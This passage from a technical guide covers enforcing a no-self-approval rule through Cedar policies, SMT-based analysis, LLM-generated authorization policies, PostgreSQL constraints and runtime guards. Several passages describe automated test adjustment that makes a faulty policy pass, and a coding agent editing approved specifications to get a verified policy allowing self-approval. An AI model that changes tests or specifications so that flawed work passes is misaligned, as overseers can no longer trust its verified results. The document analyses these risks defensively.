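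One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example in which a `forbid` blocks connections to an administrative endpoint unless a context field shows that the caller is on the administrative network. The application omits the field for all other callers instead of setting it to false, so the `forbid` fails with an error and Cedar lets those callers in.

The obvious repair is to check that the submitter exists before reading it:

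```cedar
when { resource has submitter && resource.submitter == principal }
```

This removes the error but not the fault. If there is no submitter, the condition is false, so the `forbid` does not apply and Alice can still approve the report. The fault is also harder to notice, because Cedar's response no longer lists an error. The rule has to forbid every approval except those known to be safe:

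```cedar
unless { resource has submitter && resource.submitter != principal }
```

The table shows what happens in each version when Alice, as `User::"1"`, asks to approve different reports:

| Report | `when` without `has` | `when` with `has` | `unless` with `has` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's | allows | allows | allows |
| Alice's own | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| No submitter | **allows** | **allows** | refuses |
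| Alice's own, but missing from the entity data | **allows** | **allows** | refuses |
| Alice's own, with submitter `Employee::"1"` | **allows** | **allows** | **allows** |

In the fourth row, the application sent the request without the report's data. In Cutler and colleagues' semantics, `has` is false for an entity that is not in the data, so the `unless` version denies the request.

The last row could occur if the payroll import gives people their own entity type. Two entities of different types are never equal, even with the same ID. The `==` comparison is always false and the `!=` comparison always true, so all three versions let Alice approve her own report.

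#### What the validator catches

Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema before anyone uses them. It rejects the version without `has`, because that version reads an optional attribute without checking that it exists. It accepts the other two, although one fails open. Cedar's validation guide says the validator also warns about comparisons that can never be true, such as one between a number and a string. However, validation is optional, and Cedar will run policies that fail it.

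A team could instead make `submitter` a required attribute, and the validator would then accept the version without `has`. But the schema only describes the data the application should send, and by default Cedar does not check that the data matches. Cedar offers functions that check this, but they do not confirm that every entity exists. A `forbid` that passes validation can therefore still raise an error and have no effect if the application omits the report. A team that changes its schema also needs to revalidate its existing policies.

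The application can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. This would block Alice in the version without `has`, but not in the `when` version with `has`, because that version raises no error.

The stricter rule, which bars everyone who has ever been the report's submitter, needs the same treatment for its history:

```cedar
unless {
    resource has submitter && resource.submitter != principal &&
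    resource has past_submitters &&
    !resource.past_submitters.contains(principal)
}
```

Here `past_submitters` is a set of users, which the schema must also declare. If the application leaves it out, Cedar refuses the approval.

#### Testing the reason for a refusal

Cedar's command-line tool runs tests from a file. Each test supplies a request and its entity data, then states the expected result. According to Cedar's source code, the result can include the policies responsible for the decision and the number of policies that raised errors:

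```json
"decision": "deny",
"reason": ["no-self-approval"],
"num_errors": 0
```

Checking the `reason` field catches the vacuous pass in Carol's test. If somebody deletes the `forbid`, Cedar still denies her request, but no policy caused the denial, so the list of reasons is empty and the test fails. The positive controls are still necessary because a `forbid` that matched every request would also produce the expected reason.

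### Turning the policies into logic

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a set of formulas true. To prove a rule, the solver searches for a request that breaks it. If no such request exists, the rule holds.

Let p be the principal, r the report and s(r) its submitter, if it has one. With the `unless` version of the ban, the two policies together become

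allowed(p, r) ⇔ p is an approver ∧ r has a submitter ∧ s(r) ≠ p

The property to prove is that no permitted approve request has a principal equal to `resource.submitter`. The solver therefore looks for a p and an r that satisfy

allowed(p, r) ∧ r has a submitter ∧ s(r) = p

This requires s(r) to both equal p and differ from p, which is impossible. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

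If somebody removes the `forbid`, the first formula shrinks to "p is an approver". The solver can now satisfy the second one with any approver who submitted the report. The analysis turns the solver's answer into a concrete counterexample, such as:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | `User::"A"`, a member of `Role::"approver"` |
| Action | `Action::"approve"` |
| Resource | `Report::"B"`, whose submitter is `User::"A"` |

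This is the broken handler's fault, and nobody had to think of Alice to find it.

The compiler can cover every possible request with one formula because it leaves the data unspecified. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how the compiler treats the principal and resource as unknowns, and attributes and group memberships as unknown functions. Without constraints, these functions could describe impossible data, such as two groups that each contain the other. A general rule against such cycles would have to cover infinitely many entities, and solvers often fail to finish on such formulas. But a Cedar policy can refer to only a limited number of entities, so the compiler adds the rule for those alone, which keeps the problem solvable.

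A finite test suite gives a much weaker guarantee than the solver. The table of six submitter and caller pairs includes only one self-approval by an approver, so a ban that applied only to `User::"1"` would pass every test. The solver would return a different approver as a counterexample. Unlike the solver, randomly generated tests depend on chance and may never include a self-approval.

### Choosing what to prove

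To run the query, the team writes self-approval as a policy of its own, which it uses only for analysis:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { resource has submitter && resource.submitter == principal };
```

Cedar's `disjoint` check then establishes whether any request is allowed by both this policy and the real ones:

```bash
cedar symcc --principal-type User --action 'Action::"approve"' \
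    --resource-type Report --schema expenses.cedarschema \
    disjoint --policies1 expenses.cedar --policies2 self_approval.cedar
```

The tool prints "VERIFIED" if there is no such request, and otherwise prints a counterexample.

This query does not cover reports without a submitter. If the real policies use the `when` version with `has`, the tool correctly verifies that nobody can approve a report that names them as submitter, even though any approver can approve one that names nobody. A stronger query describes the most that the real policies may ever allow:

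```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { resource has submitter && resource.submitter != principal };
```

The `implies` check proves that every request allowed by one set of policies is also allowed by another. Here it should show that the real policies stay within this limit. The two queries give these results:

| Ban in the real policies | `disjoint` from self-approval | `implies` the limit |
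|---|---|---|
| None | counterexample: an approver's own report | counterexample |
| `when` with `has` | verified | counterexample: a report with no submitter |
| `unless` with `has` | verified | verified |

The version without `has` is not in the table because the compiler accepts only policies that pass validation.

#### Proofs that pass vacuously

A proof, like a test, can succeed for the wrong reason. If the real policies deny everything, they allow no self-approvals, and both queries pass. The `always-denies` check is a positive control that should fail and print a request the policies allow.

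The self-approval policy used as the query may also match no requests. If the schema gives submitters the type `Employee` and callers the type `User`, for example, `disjoint` would pass regardless of what the real policies allow. Running `never-matches` on the self-approval policy detects this problem. The check should fail and print an example of a self-approval, so a pass means the policy can't match any request.

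Templates can cause the first problem even when the rule is correct. The source code of Cedar's command-line tool shows that the analysis ignores policy templates and prints a warning. If a team grants the approver role only through templates, as in one version of the timesheet example, the analysis includes no `permit` and verifies a system in which approvers can approve their own timesheets.

The same analysis can find a ban that blocks too much. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing application into two `permit` policies and a `forbid` on private photos. A comparison shows that the seemingly equivalent new version allows less, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. An expense team could compare its policies the same way before and after a change.

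### How far to trust the tools

A proof is unreliable if the compiler mistranslates the policies. AWS guards against this with a method that *How We Built Cedar* (2024) calls verification-guided. The developers write a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and prove properties of the model. They write a separate Rust version for applications to use, then run both on many random inputs to look for differences.

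Cutler and colleagues used the Lean model to prove that a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, and that Cedar denies any request no `permit` matches. They also proved that valid policies do not raise certain kinds of error. Work on these proofs revealed several design bugs, and random testing had found nearly two dozen more bugs by 2024.

At that time, the proof that the symbolic compiler was correct existed only on paper and covered only part of the language. Torlak has since completed it in Lean for the whole language. The proof shows that the analysis is sound, meaning that if it verifies a property, that property holds for every well-formed request, and complete, meaning that every counterexample is real. Writing the proofs took 505 hours, about three times as long as writing the model, and revealed subtle bugs in how the compiler handled policy errors. Both results assume that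 the separate solver, cvc5, is correct.

The analysis is fast enough to run on every build. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, checking whether any policy always allows or always denies, whether one policy implies another, and whether two are equivalent. The median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, and the slowest application needed 7 seconds for all 448 of its queries. Three of the eight applications contained redundant policies or policies that had no effect because of other policies.

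AWS runs a Rust version of the analysis in production. Outside AWS, developers can use the original Lean tools or a Rust library that Cedar (2025) published in November 2025. The `symcc` command used above is newer and is still labeled experimental in version 4.11.0 of the command-line tool. It is included only when the tool is built with a special option.

In version 4.11.1, `symcc` returns a success code whenever the analysis finishes, even if it has found a counterexample. Checking only that code would let through policies with no ban on self-approval. The build script should therefore read the command's output and require the word "VERIFIED" for each property and a counterexample for each positive control.

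### What the proof does not cover

Each run of `symcc` covers one combination of principal type, action and resource type. If the service adds a `bulk_approve` action, the team has to run the query again for it. The `forbid` above names only `approve`, so it would not apply to bulk approvals.

The analysis also checks each request separately. In the sequence that the state machine found earlier, Alice changes her report's submitter to Carol before approving it, so Carol is the recorded submitter and the policies correctly allow the request. To catch this, the team needs the policy that checks past submitters and an application that records them.

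The proofs assume that the entity data is complete and matches the schema. Torlak notes that without this assumption, nearly every property worth proving could fail because of missing entities. Cedar also cannot check whether the data is true. As with OPA, an application that sends the wrong submitter or caller can let Alice approve her own report, even though the proof still holds.

The proof also does not cover the application's own code, which might never call Cedar or might ignore its decision. The team still needs negative tests that run through the real application to catch these faults.

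## Authorization policies written by language models

A person could write the Cedar policies in the previous section in a few minutes, but larger applications need many more rules. Teams can now ask a language model to write these rules from a requirements document. The resulting policy might pass Cedar's validator and read well but still grant access that nobody intended.

Suppose the only sentence about approvals in the expense service's requirements is "Approvers may approve reports." A model could translate it into the previous section's `permit` policy and leave out the `forbid`. The resulting policy is valid and matches the sentence, but it lets Alice approve her own hotel bill.

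Models also make mistakes with rules that the text does state. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that policies regenerated by reasoning models were equivalent to the reference policies in 93.7% of cases, compared with only 45.8% for other models. Their new system, AutoCedar, reduces such mistakes by specifying what the policy must do before a model writes it.

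### How AutoCedar works

AutoCedar turns a requirements document into a Cedar policy in six steps:

1. A model reads the document in small parts and proposes two kinds of statement. Some define the vocabulary, such as the fact that a report has a submitter. Others describe behaviour, such as who must be able to approve reports.
2. Software checks that each statement works in Cedar. If a behaviour depends on something missing from the vocabulary, AutoCedar repairs the vocabulary first.
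3. A person compares a plain-English version of each statement with the passage it came from, and accepts or rejects it.
4. AutoCedar turns the accepted statements into a schema and a fixed set of checks, and looks for conflicts among the checks.
5. A model writes a policy. Cedar's validator and symbolic compiler test it against every check.
6. If a check fails, AutoCedar sends the model a repair message and asks for another policy. The model cannot change the checks.

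There are three main kinds of check. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a set that the policy must stay within, like the limit in the previous section's `implies` query. A liveness check requires the policy to allow at least one request from a given group. It works as a positive control, because a policy that refused everything would satisfy every ceiling.

Let sem(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. With L as all the floors combined, U as the requests that lie within every ceiling, and G as the requests in a liveness check, P passes if

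L ⊆ sem(P) ⊆ U, and sem(P) ∩ G ≠ ∅ for every G

The repair message depends on which part of this condition fails:

| Failed check | Example in the expense service | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The policy lets Carol approve a report | Tighten the policy |
| Floor | The policy stops Bob from approving Alice's report | Loosen the policy |
| Liveness | The policy refuses every approval | Expand the policy |

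When a policy fails a floor or ceiling check, the message can include the solver's counterexample. The accompanying instruction is useful because a counterexample such as "Bob, Alice's report" doesn't show whether the policy wrongly allows or wrongly refuses the request. AutoCedar also keeps a history of attempts, so it can detect when the model is alternating between two faulty versions and tell it so.

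### How well it works

Vatsa and colleagues built a benchmark of 221 authorization tasks, each with its checks already prepared. AutoCedar produced a policy that passed all the checks on every task with both models tested, at an average cost per task of four cents with GPT-5.5 and two cents with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Given the schema but no checks or feedback, GPT-5.5 wrote a fully passing policy for 176 tasks and Haiku 4.5 for only 3.

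An experiment on 100 of the tasks separated the effects of the checks and the feedback, using GPT-5.5 throughout:

| What the model received | Tasks passed (of 100) | Average failed checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same plus the approved statements, with one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary solver feedback, with repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| Full repair messages, with repeated attempts | 100 | 0 |

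The approved statements did not increase the number of complete successes, but they made the failures much smaller. Repeated attempts then fixed most of the remaining faults. The full messages cost $5.83 for the whole set, compared with $5.73 for ordinary feedback.

These results show that AutoCedar can satisfy a given set of checks, but not that it derives the right checks from a document. Vatsa and colleagues tested that separately on 200 cases with independent reference policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish.

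The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but differed from the reference. In every case the fault was in the checks, and in 16 of the 19 the only fault was a floor that included requests the reference policy denies. An unstated ban on self-approval would produce the same kind of error. The rate of such errors could be higher in practice, because a model wrote the test documents from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real requirements.

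The researchers also used real requirements documents for a healthcare system, a conference-management system and a course-registration system. They used annotated sentences in these documents to derive 316 requests with known correct decisions. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. This is a good result for rules that appear in the text, but it does not measure how often a document leaves a rule out.

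### When the document omits the no-self-approval rule

Vatsa and colleagues did not test self-approval, so the following account of what would happen is deduced from their definitions.

A requirement can give a sufficient condition for access, a necessary one, or both. A sufficient condition sets a floor, because everyone who meets it must get access, while a necessary condition sets a ceiling, because only those who meet it may have access. A complete list of permissions sets both, and the floor and ceiling are then the same.

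Suppose the document contains only "Approvers may approve reports", AutoCedar treats this as a complete list, and the reviewer accepts the resulting statements. Let A be the set of all approval requests made by approvers. Both the floor and the ceiling are then A, so a passing policy must satisfy

sem(P) = A

This set includes Alice's request to approve her own hotel bill. If a model adds the `forbid` rule from the previous section, perhaps from general knowledge of how companies handle money, the policy denies that request and fails the floor check. The solver returns an approver's own report as the counterexample, and the repair message prompts the model to loosen the policy, which here means removing the `forbid` rule. AutoCedar would then certify the result.

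Treating the list as incomplete would not prevent this, because it would remove only the ceiling, and the floor alone requires the policy to allow Alice's request. The wording "Only approvers may approve reports" would be less harmful if AutoCedar treated it only as a necessary condition. AutoCedar would then produce a ceiling but no floor, so policies with and without the ban could both pass.

#### Adding the missing sentence

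If somebody in finance then adds the rule "Nobody may approve a report they submitted," AutoCedar can treat it as a disjointness requirement, which specifies requests the policy must not allow. It checks the policy against this ban and can also remove the banned requests from floors for the same action. If S is the set of requests in which people ask to approve reports they submitted, the floor and ceiling both become A \ S, meaning all approvals by approvers except those of their own reports.

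S must be removed from the floor, because otherwise the floor would require the policy to allow Alice's request and the ceiling would forbid it, so no policy could pass. Before the model writes a policy, AutoCedar checks for such conflicts and reports any to the reviewer. The same stage checks for comparisons between mismatched types of identity, such as a staff member and a patient, so it might catch the earlier mistake of giving the submitter the type `Employee` and the caller the type `User`.

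The new sentence still leaves out imported reports with no submitter. These reports are not in S, because nobody on record submitted them, so the floor requires the policy to let approvers approve them. The safer `unless` version of the ban, which refuses such reports, would fail. The table compares three possible requirements with the policies from the previous section, assuming that each requirement is complete:

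| Requirement | No ban | `when` with `has` | `unless` with `has` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers may approve reports | passes | fails: loosen | fails: loosen |
| The same, but nobody may approve a report they submitted | fails: tighten | passes | fails: loosen |
| Approvers may approve reports whose recorded submitter is somebody else | fails: tighten | fails: tighten | passes |

Each requirement accepts exactly one of the three policies, and only the third requirement accepts the policy that fails closed. With the second requirement, AutoCedar would lead the model to replace a policy that fails closed with one that fails open.

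A reviewer could easily approve the first requirement, because the plain-English statement matches the document. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that if the source material lacks a requirement, the solver will check the wrong boundary. They also had 14 people compare policies without knowing which system had written them. The participants preferred AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers, but they were judging finished policies, so the study did not test whether reviewers notice a missing rule in the statements they approve.

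A developer could also use checks like these to train a model, by rewarding it for writing policies that pass. If the floors in the training data included self-approvals, the training would reward the model for allowing them.

### A pipeline that writes Rego and its own tests

In AutoCedar, a person approves the target. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a more automated system for Open Policy Agent. A model first breaks each sentence into up to six parts: the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose. Software compares these parts with an organisation's list of permitted terms. The model then writes a Rego policy from them, and software compiles it and checks its style. Any errors go back to the model for up to three rounds of correction.

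Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared this pipeline with a single prompt to the same Claude model, using 372 access-control statements. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, passed the style check, and passed two tests, one where access should be allowed and one where it should be refused.

| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that produced a policy | 77 | 206 |
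| Correct policies, as a share of all 372 statements | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct policies, where both methods produced one (77 statements) | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the difference in the second row comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no policy. The third row compares policy quality more fairly, and the gap there is much smaller.

Some of the single prompt's failures closely resemble faults in the expense service. A phrase such as "the assigned nurse" became a check for the nurse role, which gives access to every nurse. The mutant that replaces the submitter's identity with a role makes the same mistake. Other policies dropped a condition or omitted the rule that should deny access. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted these faults in the statements where each could occur:

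| Element that the policy needed | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| An active deny rule | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A condition about ownership | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A condition about status | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The samples are too small to give reliable rates. A missing deny rule is harmless if the application queries `allow`, as the handler in the section on Open Policy Agent does, but not if it queries only `deny`.

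#### Why the tests can miss a self-approval

The pipeline derives both the policy and its tests from the same six parts, so if the model loses a condition when it breaks up the sentence, both will probably omit it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their measure of correctness does not establish that a policy matches the original intent, and they plan to separate test generation from policy generation. Tests that take their expected outcome from the code have the same weakness, as described in the section on property-based tests.

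One of the pipeline's repair steps could do particular harm here. Before running a test that should refuse access, the software checks whether the test's input satisfies every condition for access in the generated policy. If it does, the software treats the input as wrong and changes it so that one condition fails. Suppose the model generates a test in which Alice tries to approve her own report, but the policy has no ban on self-approval. Alice satisfies every condition in that policy, so the software would change the test, perhaps by removing her approver role, which would turn the Alice test into the Carol test. The changed test would pass even though the policy still allows self-approval.

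The pipeline has two safeguards that compare the policy with the original sentence. One checks for phrases such as "their own records" and, if it finds one, requires a condition that the resource's owner equals the caller. It would not be triggered by "Approvers may approve reports", which doesn't mention ownership. Even if the sentence included "their own reports", a rule with the required condition could still be wrong, because the equality blocks self-approval in a `deny` rule but would let approvers approve only their own reports in an `allow` rule.

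### Turning an agent's instructions into Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, apply a similar method to AI agents. Their system takes an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and a written policy, and produces Cedar rules that control which tools the agent may use and how. It generates the schema from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro writes candidate rules, and two critics check them. The first uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, schema violations, conflicts and rules that have no effect. The second, another language model, assesses whether the rules match the source documents.

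Mondl and colleagues tested the system on recordings of an agent working with medical records. For an earlier study, Hong and colleagues had written the policy's 88 rules with the help of GPT-5.2 and implemented 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules that covered more of the policy, then replayed the recordings to see which runs those Cedar rules would have blocked.

In the runs behind the headline result, Hong and colleagues' safeguards were already active and had reduced violations of the 23 rules to zero. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs (55.7%) and 42 of 49 runs with prompts designed to provoke violations (85.7%). They blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record.

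A block rate this high is hard to interpret, because a single rule against all writing would have blocked 86 of 86. The researchers measured how much of the policy their rules enforce, but not how often the rules stop legitimate work. Testing refusals without positive controls has the same drawback.

One published rule, based on the policy text, forbids marking a service request as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Another, which a model copied from the earlier study's server code, forbids every priority except "stat", the medical term for immediate. Each rule is understandable on its own, but together they block any service request with a stated priority unless the user has asked for urgency.

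Two other rules show how easily generated policies can differ in what they do with missing data. Both require the user to confirm a change before the agent writes it, and both read the same field:

| Rule | When it forbids writing | If the session data is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity first | The data exists and shows no confirmation | Fails open |
| Obtain confirmation of the content | Unless the data exists and shows confirmation | Fails closed |

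The first is structured like the `when` version of the self-approval ban, and the second like the `unless` version. Each fired 416 times in the replayed runs, so the results did not show the difference.

The rule set starts with a policy that permits everything, and the other rules take permissions away. Any action that no rule forbids is therefore allowed. An expense service with this design would let Carol, as well as Alice, approve reports unless somebody had written both the role requirement and the no-self-approval rule.

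### Where a person has to supply the rule

The three systems take their expected outcomes from different oracles:

| System | Oracle | Human approval | Likely result if nobody states the no-self-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | Floors, ceilings and liveness checks drawn from the requirements | Required before the model writes the policy | A floor can require self-approval |
| Rego pipeline | Tests drawn from the parts of each sentence and adjusted to fit the generated policy | Optional | The tests pass without the ban |
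| Agent instructions to Cedar | General Cedar checks and a model's judgement of the source documents | Not part of the generation loop | The policy that permits everything allows self-approval |

AutoCedar has the strongest oracle when the statements are correct, because the solver covers every possible request. But if the statements omit the ban, the solver could reject a policy that includes it. In Mondl and colleagues' system, the model that judges the rules could also reject an unstated ban as too strict. In that system and the Rego pipeline, a model might still add the ban from general knowledge and keep it, but this isn't guaranteed.

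Someone in finance therefore has to state the rule in the requirements before any of these systems runs. For a single approval, a suitable rule is "An approver may approve a report only if it has a recorded submitter and that submitter is someone else." The same person should also decide how the rule applies to the cases described earlier, such as delegates, editors and resubmitted reports.

A reviewer next decides whether to approve AutoCedar's statements. A reviewer who sees only "Approvers must be able to approve reports" may not think of Alice. The review should therefore include concrete requests that cover the six pairs of submitter and caller from the first section and a report with no submitter. AutoCedar can already present some choices as concrete requests when two possible readings of a requirement lead to different decisions.

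The team can also check the floor itself before a model writes any policy. Floors are Cedar policies, so the `implies` query from the previous section can test whether everything the floor allows stays within the limit that finance approved. With the original one-sentence requirement, the query would return a counterexample such as an approver's own report, and with the first corrected version it would return a report with no submitter.

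AutoCedar keeps the accepted statements so that a team can edit them and generate a new policy when the requirements change. Those statements need the same protection as the approved tests. If a coding agent could edit them, it could remove the ban on self-approval and obtain a verified policy that allows it.

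## Database constraints, run-time guards and audits of approval records

A correct policy has no effect on a route that never queries the policy engine, and static analysis can miss raw SQL or a separate program that writes to the same tables. A database constraint covers both cases because it is a rule attached to the table itself, and the database checks it on every write, whether from the approval handler, a bulk import or a developer running SQL by hand.

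### A CHECK constraint and missing values

Suppose for the moment that the expense service stores the approver in the reports table, in a column that stays empty until somebody approves the report. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, one statement adds the rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE reports
    ADD CONSTRAINT no_self_approval
    CHECK (approver_id <> submitter_id);
```

The operator `<>` means "not equal". If the broken handler tries to store Alice as the approver of her own hotel bill, PostgreSQL raises an error and leaves the row unchanged.

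The constraint fails open when a value is missing. SQL represents a missing value as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives NULL instead of true or false. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, a row satisfies a CHECK if the expression is either true or null:

| `approver_id` | `submitter_id` | Comparison | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Bob) | 1 (Alice) | true | accepts |
| 1 (Alice) | 1 (Alice) | false | refuses |
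| NULL | 1 (Alice) | NULL | accepts |
| 1 (Alice) | NULL | NULL | **accepts** |

A report with no approver should pass, because nobody has approved it yet. But Alice should not be able to approve an imported report with no recorded submitter, since it might be her own. The simplest remedy is to declare `submitter_id` as `NOT NULL`. If some imports really have no submitter, the constraint can demand one at the time of approval:

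```sql
CHECK (approver_id IS NULL
       OR (submitter_id IS NOT NULL AND approver_id <> submitter_id))
```

The condition `approver_id IS DISTINCT FROM submitter_id`, which developers may use to handle NULL, still accepts an approval when only one of the IDs is NULL. It always returns true or false, and it returns true for 1 and NULL because it treats them as distinct.

### When approvals have their own table

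The expense service stores each approval as a separate record, so the submitter's and approver's IDs are in different tables. A CHECK constraint can use only the columns of its own row. A developer can get around this by putting a query inside a function, but according to the PostgreSQL documentation, such a constraint may only appear to work in simple tests. PostgreSQL evaluates it only when somebody writes to the approvals table, so a later change of submitter in the reports table would go unchecked. Restoring a backup could also fail, because the restore might load approvals before the reports they refer to.

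The solution is to copy the submitter's ID into each approval and use a foreign key to keep the copy accurate. A foreign key requires the values in one table to match a row in another:

```sql
ALTER TABLE reports
    ALTER COLUMN submitter_id SET NOT NULL,
    ADD UNIQUE (id, submitter_id);

CREATE TABLE approvals (
    id           bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    report_id    bigint NOT NULL,
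    submitter_id bigint NOT NULL,
    approver_id  bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES users,
    FOREIGN KEY (report_id, submitter_id)
        REFERENCES reports (id, submitter_id),
    CONSTRAINT no_self_approval CHECK (approver_id <> submitter_id)
);
```

The `UNIQUE` line adds no restriction, because report IDs are already unique. It is needed because PostgreSQL lets a foreign key refer only to columns that are declared unique together.

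Alice submitted report 17, so the reports table contains the pair (17, 1). These are the possible approvals:

| `report_id` | `submitter_id` | `approver_id` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 2 (Bob) | PostgreSQL accepts it |
| 17 | 1 | 1 (Alice) | The CHECK refuses it |
| 17 | 3 | 1 (Alice) | The foreign key refuses it, because report 17 is not Carol's |
| 17 | NULL | 1 (Alice) | `NOT NULL` refuses it |

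Without `NOT NULL`, the approval in the last row would satisfy both of the other constraints. The CHECK would evaluate to NULL, which counts as a pass. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a row with a NULL in any foreign-key column by default needs no match in the other table.

The foreign key also closes the timing gap mentioned in the section on property-based tests. Suppose the handler reads Alice as the submitter, and somebody changes the submitter to Bob before the handler saves Bob's approval. The handler then tries to store submitter 1 (Alice) for report 17, and the database returns an error because the reports table no longer contains that pair.

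A report can still be marked "approved" without an approval in two ways. The broken handler sets the status before it creates the approval, so if the database refuses the approval, the report stays marked "approved" unless both writes belong to one transaction, which the database applies or discards as a whole. A general edit route could also set the status without creating an approval. The payment job should therefore pay only reports that have a row in the approvals table.

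The guard in the handler is still useful because it gives Alice a proper refusal instead of a database error. The constraint needs its own test, which inserts a self-approval directly and checks that the error names `no_self_approval`, since an unrelated error, such as one from a missing column, could otherwise pass the test. The test also inserts Bob's approval to check that valid approvals succeed. It fails if a migration drops the constraint or marks it `NOT ENFORCED`, which leaves the constraint in the table's definition but stops PostgreSQL from checking it.

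PostgreSQL will not add the constraint if the table already contains self-approvals. A team can add it as `NOT VALID` instead. PostgreSQL then checks new data but not existing rows until somebody validates the constraint, as EDB's *The Subtle Shift* explains.

### When the submitter changes after approval

Suppose Bob has approved Alice's report 17, and an administrator then changes its submitter. The approval still contains the old pair, (17, 1), which no longer matches. The foreign key's `ON UPDATE` setting determines what happens:

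| `ON UPDATE` | New submitter is Bob | New submitter is Carol |
|---|---|---|
| `NO ACTION` (default) | refuses | refuses |
| `RESTRICT` | refuses | refuses |
| `CASCADE` | refuses, because the updated approval fails the CHECK | accepts, and changes the approval to match |
| `SET NULL` | refuses, because the columns are `NOT NULL` | refuses, for the same reason |

For financial records, `NO ACTION` is a better choice than `CASCADE`. `CASCADE` blocks a change of submitter only when it would create a self-approval, but for any other change it rewrites the approval, which would then show that Bob approved Carol's report when he had approved Alice's. With `NO ACTION`, an administrator who needs to correct the submitter has to withdraw the approval first, and somebody then approves the corrected report.

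No setting prevents Alice from approving her own report if she changes the submitter first. When she changes it to Carol and then approves the report, the reports table contains (17, 3), the approval matches that row, and Alice's ID, 1, differs from Carol's, 3. The database needs a list of past submitters to refuse the approval.

### Variants that need a trigger

Constraints can express more of the variants than one might expect:

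| Variant of the rule | How the database can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Nobody approves a payment to themselves | Copy `claimant_id` too, and add a second CHECK |
| Nobody's delegate approves for them | A CHECK that `authority_id` differs from `submitter_id` |
| Two approvals come from two accounts | `UNIQUE (report_id, approver_id)` |
| Nobody edits a report after approval | Add the version number to the foreign key |
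| An override needs a second person | A CHECK that also reads `override_by` |
| Past submitters and editors may not approve | Trigger |
| A large claim needs two approvals before payment | Trigger |

The last two depend on a varying number of rows in other tables. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when somebody changes a table, and it can query any table it likes. This one refuses an approval by anybody in the list of past submitters:

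```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_past_submitter() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
    PERFORM 1 FROM reports WHERE id = NEW.report_id FOR UPDATE;
    IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM report_submitters
               WHERE report_id = NEW.report_id
                 AND user_id = NEW.approver_id) THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'approver has submitted this report';
    END IF;
    RETURN NEW;
END
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

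CREATE TRIGGER refuse_past_submitter
    BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE ON approvals
    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_past_submitter();
```

The `PERFORM` line locks the report. Without it, one transaction could add Alice to the list while another stored her approval, and neither would see the other's uncommitted change. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* describes two ways to prevent this. A team can use explicit locks, as here, or run every transaction at the "serializable" level, where PostgreSQL cancels one of the conflicting transactions and the application retries it.

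The lock works only if code that adds a submitter also takes it. The `report_submitters` table therefore needs a matching trigger that locks the report and rejects any new submitter who has already approved it. A constraint needs no explicit lock or matching trigger, so a trigger is worth its complexity only where a constraint cannot express the rule.

Triggers can also undermine a foreign key. A team that wants approvals to be permanent might write a trigger that silently cancels every change to them. If the foreign key uses `CASCADE`, changing the report's submitter to Bob would succeed, but the trigger would cancel the matching update to the approval. PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* warns that this can leave data that violates the foreign key. A trigger that raises an error avoids the problem because the whole command then fails.

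All these rules compare whatever IDs the application writes, so the IDs must be comparable. A background job that stores its own service account as the approver will satisfy every rule.

### Guards that watch the running program

Some tools check the rule while the application runs, without changing its database tables. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write such rules as annotations in Python code. It is designed for fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer normally reports a fault only when the program crashes, and the program doesn't crash when someone approves their own hotel bill. Anota therefore turns every violation of an annotation into a crash.

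One kind of annotation marks a point that the program must not reach if a condition is true. It can express the no-self-approval rule directly:

```python
    EXECUTION.BLOCK(report.submitter_id == current_user.id)
    report.status = "approved"
```

With annotations, the fuzzer found 43 of 47 known flaws in Python packages, and a separate search of popular Python projects found 22 new ones. It also detected all 35 flaws in four deliberately vulnerable applications. Without annotations, it detected none of those 35, even when the researchers gave it the inputs that trigger them. The overhead was about 10% for tracking every variable and 5% for recording every system call.

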